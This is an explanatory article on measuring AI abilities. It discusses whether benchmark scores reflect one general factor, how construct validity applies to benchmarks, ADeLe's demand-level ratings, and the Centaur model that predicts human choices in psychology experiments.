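In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that whenever a set of tests has only positive correlations, algebra guarantees a leading factor that is positively related to all of them. Finding a general factor is therefore not a separate discovery from finding the positive correlations. Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average one factor accounted for 47% of the variance.

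### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Developers work on all of these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

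The scores look much the same in the contingent world and the deep world. Suppose two companies in the contingent world train their models on the same ten abilities, but one has twice the budget. Its models will probably do better on all ten, and a table of such models' scores will have a large first component, as it would in a deep world. The Bayes factor between the two readings is therefore close to 1, as it was for the two-digit problems that both of the teacher's possible pupils could solve.

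AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, and this alone made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks. The benchmark tables leave out systems like AlphaGo, and the correlations between benchmark scores would be weaker if researchers included them.

Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement carried over to everything else. But training on that data may carry over widely anyway.

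The *ADELE technical blog*, which favours rating tasks by the abilities they demand, objects that language models perform too unevenly to have only one to three underlying abilities. This counts against a pure version of the deep reading. It is less of a problem for a general factor that leaves half the variance unexplained, since performance could still be very uneven.

In a deep world, a high score on existing benchmarks is good evidence that a model will do well on a new kind of task. In a contingent world, the scores are weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks that nobody has trained for, though developers may be able to keep raising every score for as long as they can pay for the training.

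### Thomson's independent skills

If different benchmarks measure separate abilities, those abilities may correlate because developers improve them together. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that test scores can also correlate when the underlying abilities don't.

Suppose models have ten skills that vary equally and independently from one model to the next, and a test score is the sum of the skills the test requires. One test uses skills 1 to 6 and another uses skills 3 to 8, so they share four. The covariance of the two scores is four times the variance of a single skill, and each score's variance is six times that of a single skill, so the correlation is 4/6, or about 0.67.

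Scores can also rise together when no skill is common to all the tests, so the pattern doesn't require anything like the four shared skills above, which might themselves be considered a kind of general ability. Suppose there are five tests and ten independent, equally important skills. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so let each skill be necessary for a different trio. Every test then uses six skills, and any two tests share three, which gives a correlation of 3/6 = 0.5. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the variance, and the other four components for 10% each. This looks like one strong general ability plus noise, even though each skill matters for only three of the tests.

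Shalizi's essay includes a larger simulation, with 1,000 imaginary people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of the abilities contributed to every test, yet one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check of whether a single factor is enough to explain the correlations. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new assignments of abilities to tests, one factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average. He doesn't propose this as a realistic model of the mind. Real intelligence tests fail the single-factor check, so if anything the simulated scores fit a single factor better than real ones do.

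Different AI benchmarks may require some of the same abilities. A physics problem and a coding task, for example, may both call for careful reading, some algebra and keeping track of intermediate results. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that it seems impossible to make a test that measures only one thing, so some overlap is probably inevitable. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that Thomson's model can come arbitrarily close to the correlations that a factor model produces, so correlations alone cannot show which model is right.

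### Adding model size

AI researchers have an advantage over Spearman and Thomson because they often know how the models they test were made. Scaling laws describe how language models improve as developers increase parameters, training data and computing power. No comparable laws exist for people, and factor models borrowed from psychology leave scaling out.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposed a way to include it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models that closed to new entries in March 2025.

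An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. It rose with the number of parameters, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × abilities + error specific to the task

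The model uses five abilities, each with its own weight. The transformation allows for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, since multiple-choice scores level off near chance at the bottom and 100% at the top. The first step comes from scaling laws and the second from factor analysis.

The three largest factors in the fitted model account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so no single factor dominates. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third, which appears mainly in the largest models, as keeping track of changes over many steps.

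He says that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion, but in his own results, a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term split the variance almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so how general the ability looks depends partly on a technical choice about the shape of the relation. A correlation with size also doesn't show that a general ability is unreal. Extra parameters might improve one underlying ability or many separate ones, and either would produce a factor that correlates with size.

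Kearns also tested how well the model predicts tasks left out of the fit. He removed one task at a time and estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18. He then related these abilities to the removed task using the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared errors were:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
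| Scaling laws based on PCA | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

Scores on other tasks clearly help predict the score on a new task, much more than size alone does. The structured model's advantage over PCA is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events. The removed tasks also came from the same collection and had the same multiple-choice format as the rest, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the abilities extend to new kinds of task.

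### Comparing rival structures

Kearns derived his factors from the data. Researchers can instead specify several structures in advance and test which fits best. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, whose subjects included general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

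The simplest structures had one general factor for everything, or a separate and unrelated factor for each benchmark. Others allowed the separate factors to correlate, or placed a general factor above them. In a bifactor structure, each answer depends directly on a general factor and on a factor specific to its benchmark:

tendency to answer correctly = a × general factor + b × benchmark factor − difficulty

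Hardy and colleagues measured how closely each structure reproduced the correlations between questions, using an error measure called RMSEA. They also measured how well it predicted held-out answers, using a score called AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers. Four of the structures show why they needed both:

| Structure | Error in correlations (RMSEA) | Held-out prediction (AUC) |
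|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure fitted the correlations best but predicted held-out answers much worse than the simpler ones, a typical sign of overfitting. The structure with unrelated factors predicted well but did not capture the connections between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain bifactor structure, which did well on both measures.

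They also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit was weak evidence that the real benchmarks measure distinct abilities. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

The general factor in this analysis again tracked model size closely, but its ranking of the very top models differed from the leaderboard's. Only one model was in the top 1% of both. The bifactor structure describes the data better than its rivals do, but its general factor could still be one underlying ability, many abilities that grow with size, or a set of overlapping skills.

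### Evidence that could separate the readings

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that did not leak into the training data, and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. It should correlate if models have a deep ability, but not if their abilities were trained separately. But outsiders rarely know what developers trained on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract more attention, which could make weak correlations seem more common than they are.

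Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes (Raven's matrices), searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the idea that a shared capacity underlies the scores. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three tests, so the image version of the matrices may have tested vision as much as reasoning.

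Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced another candidate, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience. The systems appear to struggle with it, but low scores alone would not favour either reading, because the test might just be hard. It would be more useful to know whether the models that lead on other benchmarks also lead on this one.

An intervention would be more decisive. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on a single skill and the other on an equal amount of unrelated material, and compare them on many benchmarks. If a single underlying ability produces all the scores and the training improves it, every score should rise. If the abilities are separate, only scores on tests of the trained skill should rise. Thomson's model predicts a result in between. In the example with ten skills and five tests, improving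 one skill raises scores on only three of the five tests.

The closest evidence so far comes from Hardy and colleagues, who compared models with and without a form of instruction-following training, adjusting for model size and submitter. The trained models were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following, but 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories and puzzles. For comparison, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor. Differences in opposite directions are hard to explain if developers can only raise or lower a single ability. However, Hardy and colleagues did not train the models themselves, and developers who chose this training may have made other choices that affected the scores.

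## Whether a test measures the ability it is named for

Developers give benchmarks names like "Reasoning" or "MedCalcBench", but the questions may not test the ability the name suggests. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and personality, which nobody can measure directly. They call what a test is meant to measure a "construct", and they look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test does measure its construct.

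A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers use as a benchmark. Competitors cannot use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers.

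Convergent validity means that a test's scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same or a related ability. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems, should rank models in much the same order as a new set of similar problems. When researchers tested models on such a set, scores dropped significantly, probably because GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. Scores would probably drop further for models trained on more of the questions, which could change the ranking, whereas an equal drop for every model would not.

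A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not depend on abilities it is not meant to measure. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but a model must first find the relevant figures in the patient's information. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rated the questions on 18 kinds of demand. Searching the text was the only substantial demand that varied much between questions.

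Criterion validity means that scores predict an outcome outside the test. In WebShop, AI agents shop on a mock website for things that real people asked for. If WebShop has criterion validity, the agents that score highest on it should also do best on real shopping sites.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often developers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, of which 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out irrelevant papers, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each.

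| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining the ability | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparing results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Comparing models with people | 32.4% |
| Using statistical tests or reporting uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities or traits whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, developers chose questions purely because the data were easy to get, and for another 27.0% they did so in part.

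The lack of statistics matters because small differences between models are often noise. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84. If we treat their answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the second model may be no better.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts answered the same questions about 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review measures what developers reported, and a benchmark can be a good test even if nobody has written down the evidence that it is. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

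Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define the ability being tested, keep unrelated demands out of the test, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, check for leaks into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. Some of this is easy. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model, but developers can test formatting separately or let the model try again if only the format was wrong.

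Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K and conclude that it is generally a valid test of school maths. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because its developers attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logic. Scores can therefore support a narrow claim about ability much better than a broader one.

### Three accounts of validity

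To check convergent and discriminant validity, researchers need to know which abilities should correlate. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid and argues that researchers should first ask how abilities are related.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations that connects it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. On their account, a test is valid if its scores show the relations that the network predicts. Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane focused instead on the argument from a score to an interpretation or a decision, and required evidence for that particular use of the score. Denny Borsboom's stricter, causal account requires that the ability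 exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

Cronbach and Meehl would have the teacher check whether marks in multiplication correlate with marks in division, as a theory of arithmetic skill predicts. Messick and Kane would ask whether the marks justify what she wants to do with them, such as moving a pupil to a harder class. Borsboom would ask what produced the marks. If all her pupils had memorised the table of products, differences in memory would explain the differences in their marks, and the test would not be a valid measure of skill at multiplication.

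Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding for research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to reason, rather than only behave in ways that resemble reasoning, and researchers have mostly traced only narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside models. Messick and Kane's account avoids this problem but gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

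Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. Researchers first choose a network, and he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, broad abilities such as reasoning, and a general factor at the top. They then build and check a benchmark for each task. Next, they combine the task scores into a reasoning score and test whether it relates to other scores as the theory predicts. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the results disagree with the theory, the researchers revise the benchmarks or the network.

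This works less well for AI models than for people, because most AI benchmark scores rise together, even across different subjects. A new reasoning benchmark will therefore probably pass the convergent check whatever it measures. But it may well fail the discriminant check, because newer models tend to be better at both reasoning and emotional intelligence. Researchers would at least have to compare models of similar age and size, or predict which correlations should be stronger.

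A mismatch between benchmark results and a human theory is also hard to interpret. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The benchmarks may be bad, or the two abilities may be less closely connected in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. He also argues for starting with a human theory, because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. But if researchers always blame the benchmarks, they will never discover that the human theory doesn't fit language models.

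Borsboom objects to networks because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. That defence is reasonable, but researchers can also get causal evidence without deciding whether reasoning exists inside a model. Asadi and colleagues did this by removing the images from visual benchmarks. Correlations between those benchmarks might never have shown how well models could do without the images, because shortcuts in the wording could raise all the scores together.

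A network is a good way to spell out what a broad term like "reasoning" means, but validity does not always seem to require one. For a narrow ability, such as multiplying whole numbers, the standard of success already defines what the test should measure. Researchers testing a broad ability need experiments as well as a network.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that puts questions and models on the same scales. They applied it to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

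They first wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate every question. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds: "If all A are B, some B are C, no C are D ..." (Nothing does.)

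They then plotted each model's success rate against each demand. Most questions make several demands, so at each level they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher. To these points they fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − demand)))

Here s sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When ability equals demand, the chance of success is 50%, so a model's ability is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3. If s were 1, it would have a 57% chance on the question about A and E, and a 33% chance on a level 5 question.

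An ability level depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the selected natural science questions right, and its ability level was 4.3. If Zhou and colleagues had included each level 5 question 500 times, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability level, would have stayed the same.

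The ratings also help explain scores that seem to conflict. The DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question has a level of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, well below the model's abilities of 4.5 and 4.3. On hard OlymMATH questions, these levels are around 4 or even 5. The model also scored only 59.1% on GPQA, whose questions need less reasoning than OlymMATH's but more scientific knowledge.

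Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to judge the 20 benchmarks. A benchmark had to place substantial and varied demands on the abilities its developers named, and low demands on all others. None met both conditions. The second condition is strict, since even a good test of advanced mathematics may require careful reading and picking out relevant information. The lack of varied demands is a more serious problem. In MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, demands varied enough in only one of the areas it was meant to cover, applied science.

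### Forecasting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained it on the 19 numbers for each question and the model's past results. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with an 8-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

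The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives the results as AUCs. Here AUC is the chance that the forecast ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages, which give more weight to the more accurate models, are:

| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
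| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks, but they were better out of distribution. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

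The advantage on new benchmarks was large for GPT-4o (0.83 against 0.74) but very small for OpenAI's o1 (0.71 against 0.70), which reasons at length before answering. Today's leading models are more like o1 in this respect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to challenge the best models.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B do on unfamiliar tasks. That figure appears to come from the AUCs for predictions on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. On new benchmarks, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.82. An AUC is also not the percentage of correct predictions.

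### What the profile explains

A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its profile, which shows what kinds of question it is likely to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this a causal explanation and use it to reason about hypothetical cases. They say that if the DeepSeek model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would barely change, but that a fall to 1 would lower the score sharply.

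This prediction is plausible, but they did not test it by changing a model's ability or by raising one demand while holding the others fixed. In their questions, ratings for learning and abstraction correlate above 0.8 with ratings for logical reasoning. When a model fails a question rated high on both, we cannot tell from that failure alone which demand was responsible.

A profile also doesn't show how a model gets its answers. A pupil who works in columns but makes carrying mistakes with three-digit numbers could have the same profile, and the same forecasts, as the pupil who memorised the table. But practice at carrying would help only the pupil who works in columns. In Marr's terms, the profile describes the computational level in detail but doesn't specify the algorithm.

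Citing low ability to explain failures on demanding questions is also somewhat circular, because researchers infer the low ability from those same failures. The inferred ability is more informative when it correctly predicts failures on new questions, which is why results on new benchmarks matter.

The scales need more checking. Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can solve a question at a given level, which would be one in a thousand at level 4. But they also suggest level 4 for the Sally–Anne task, which most five-year-olds get right. In this task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the scales properly.

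GPT-4o produced the ratings and was also one of the 15 models under test. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 question-and-rubric pairs and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o agreed well with the resulting ratings, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave similarly accurate forecasts, so the results do not depend on GPT-4o alone. But the researchers found some questions beyond their expertise, so agreement with their ratings is a weaker check on the hardest questions.

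Zhou and colleagues say that a model's abilities do not depend on which other models or benchmarks they include. This is clearly true of other models, since they calculate each model's profile separately. In their supplementary information, however, they acknowledge that their method of selecting questions depends on how demands correlate in the battery. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), lists 5,631 questions from MMLU-Pro, about a third of the total, and only 22 zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle. A different mixture of questions could change the ability estimates even if every rating stayed the same.

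### Lessons from animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants can often explain the same behaviour in two ways. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should adopt these psychologists' methods.

One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, even when his trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw tiny changes in people's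 expressions.

Testing Hans in more subjects would not have exposed the mistake. His scores in arithmetic and music might even have risen and fallen together, depending on how easily he could read the questioner, and a statistician might have found a general factor in them. Pfungst found the mistake because he thought of another explanation, that Hans was responding to the questioner's cues, and tested him without those cues.

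Finding the right control can take years. In 2007, researchers showed infants one puppet that helped a climber up a hill and another that pushed it down. Almost all the infants reached for the helper, which suggested a preference for helpful behaviour. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When the group made it bounce after being pushed down instead, infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it. When it bounced in both scenes, they chose each puppet about equally often. The researcher who led the original study replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

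Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI, where reviewers often dismiss replications as lacking novelty. Besides controls, she recommends varying the questions, investigating how systems reach their answers, separating competence from performance, and studying errors and negative results. She also warns researchers about their own tendency to see human traits in other things, as when people mistake a terrified monkey's expression for a happy smile.

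Her group applied some of this advice to ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Each puzzle tests a simple concept, such as inside and outside. The researchers gave the grids to OpenAI's o3 and two other models as arrays of numbers, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, whereas people saw only the colours.

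A model may not have used the rule it states. However, the models' rules almost always matched the grids they produced, even when the grids were wrong, which is some evidence that the rules and the grids came from the same process. When the models received images instead of numbers, they solved far fewer puzzles, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the grid's dimensions wrong. The scores therefore understated how often the models found the intended rule from images and overstated how often they found it from numbers.

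## Centaur, a language model fitted to 160 psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compared it with established psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of task. Centaur predicted people's choices better than these models did in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues regard it as a step towards the unified theory of the mind that Newell wanted. Most critics accept that Centaur predicts well, but doubt that it works by the same principles as people or explains how people think.

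### Training data and method

Binz and colleagues first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory, learning and planning, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. The researchers turned each participant's whole session into text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In the transcript of a category-learning experiment, for example, the participant might see a big black square, press C and then be told that the correct category is R.

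They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on large amounts of text. They left these parameters unchanged and added small "adapters" to its layers. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. With an adapter, its output is:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α is a fixed number, and L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices that the researchers train. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million numbers. Centaur's adapters have a rank of 8, so L₁ would have 8 columns, L₂ would have 8 rows, and together they would contain 16,000 numbers. The adapters add about 100 million parameters to the model, an increase of 0.15%.

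Training adjusted the adapters to make the participants' responses more probable. It took about five days on one graphics processor and went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting. Binz and colleagues used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and the other 10% for testing.

### Negative log-likelihood

People often choose differently in the same situation, so a model of their behaviour should give each option a probability instead of making a single guess. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores these probabilities:

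NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual first choice, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Scores are in nats, and lower scores are better.

Suppose the model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two choices a participant made. The NLL is (0.105 + 0.916)/2, or 0.511. Calculating e^(−NLL) turns the score back into a probability, here 0.6. This is the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.4, which we can treat as the typical probability the model gave to the person's choices. A score of 0.528 means a typical probability of about 0.59. A model that always gives two options equal probability scores ln 2, or 0.693.

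A typical probability of 0.59 is different from 59% accuracy. If there are two options and the model gives exactly 0.59 to the chosen one every time, the other option always gets 0.41, so the model's accuracy is 100%.

On held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44 nats per choice, Llama without the adapters 0.58, and the psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57. Small differences per choice add up over a session. Centaur's average lead over the psychological models, 0.13 nats per choice, makes a sequence of 100 choices e^13, or about 440,000, times more probable under Centaur.

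### Altered tasks and new domains

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task. In the original, which Psych-101 includes, a player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other. The player then trades with one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets.

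Another test was Maggie's farm, a gambling task with three options. Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options or more than three, but none with three. The researchers also used questions based on the American law school admission test, because they had left experiments on logical reasoning out of the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
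| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores can be compared only within a row because the number of possible responses differs between rows. Centaur did best in every row. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

The psychological models were at a disadvantage, however. For Maggie's farm, the researchers used parameters fitted to a task with two options, whereas a psychologist would normally refit the model to the new task. The model scored 0.98, slightly better than guessing among three options, which scores ln 3, or 1.10. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues add in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists typically fit such models to each person separately and test them on that person's other choices,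 but this comparison used one set of parameters for everybody. It also left out models built in cognitive architectures, programs such as Soar and ACT-R that specify a fixed structure for the whole mind. Centaur clearly transfers better than the models in the comparison, but they may not have been the best psychological models for each task.

### How much size matters

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, investigated whether such a model needs 70 billion parameters. They trained 14 models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On held-out participants, size made little difference. Training improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, which raised its typical probability from 0.48 to 0.59. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524, and the same small model did better than that, at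 0.513, when they gave it larger adapters. (These scores are averages over 38 tasks and are not comparable with the 0.44 above.)

Model size mattered much more on new experiments than on familiar ones. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. Among the eight models that could read equally long transcripts, scores spanned 0.028 nats on familiar experiments. On the new experiments they spanned 0.244, from about 0.79 to 1.03, and the largest models did best. All 14 trained models beat the best model without such training on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. Models that score almost the same on held-out participants can therefore differ greatly in how well they transfer to new experiments.

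Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to show that training a language model to be a helpful assistant usually makes it worse at predicting people's responses. Centaur's training instead improved its predictions on tasks that were new to it, by an average of d = 0.28, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. This is a small effect by the usual conventions, and the standard error is 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. Training on psychology experiments seems to have modestly improved Centaur's predictions for other experiments.

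### Removing the task

Centaur might predict people's choices well without using much information about the task. If participants tend to repeat their last choice, for example, a model could do fairly well using only the keys they pressed. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised this possibility in 2025. When they removed crucial task information from four experiments, Centaur still predicted choices much better than the psychological models did.

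Centaur might have worked out the task from the text that remained. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They compared three conditions with the original:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No instructions | Better than the psychological models on all four tasks |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to choose J | Better than the psychological models on all four tasks |
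| Nothing left but the choices | Better than the psychological models on two tasks |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of the information those conditions removed. The instruction to choose J is also a weaker test than it seems, because the participants had never received it and the transcripts showed them pressing other keys. Even an observer who understood the instruction would stop expecting J after watching someone press I ten times.

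Oh and Gobet tried to find out which information such models use. They divided the text into four channels: the instructions I, the stimuli S that the participant sees, the feedback F after each choice, and the choices C. The model's task is to estimate the probability of the next choice given all four. The strongest version of the shortcut explanation is a hypothesis they call history sufficiency:

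Cₜ₊₁ ⊥ {I, S, F} | C₁:ₜ

This means that once we know a participant's choices up to time t, the instructions, stimuli and feedback provide no further information about the next choice. Equivalently:

P(Cₜ₊₁ | I, S, F, C₁:ₜ) = P(Cₜ₊₁ | C₁:ₜ)

The hypothesis would be true of someone who alternates between two keys regardless of what is on the screen, but not of someone who decides whether to plant each tree by looking at its leaves, as participants do in one of the experiments Liu and Ding used.

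A weaker hypothesis, format sufficiency, is that the models use the arrangement of the text but not what it says. To test this, Oh and Gobet replaced the content of stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", and kept the layout. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − original NLL)

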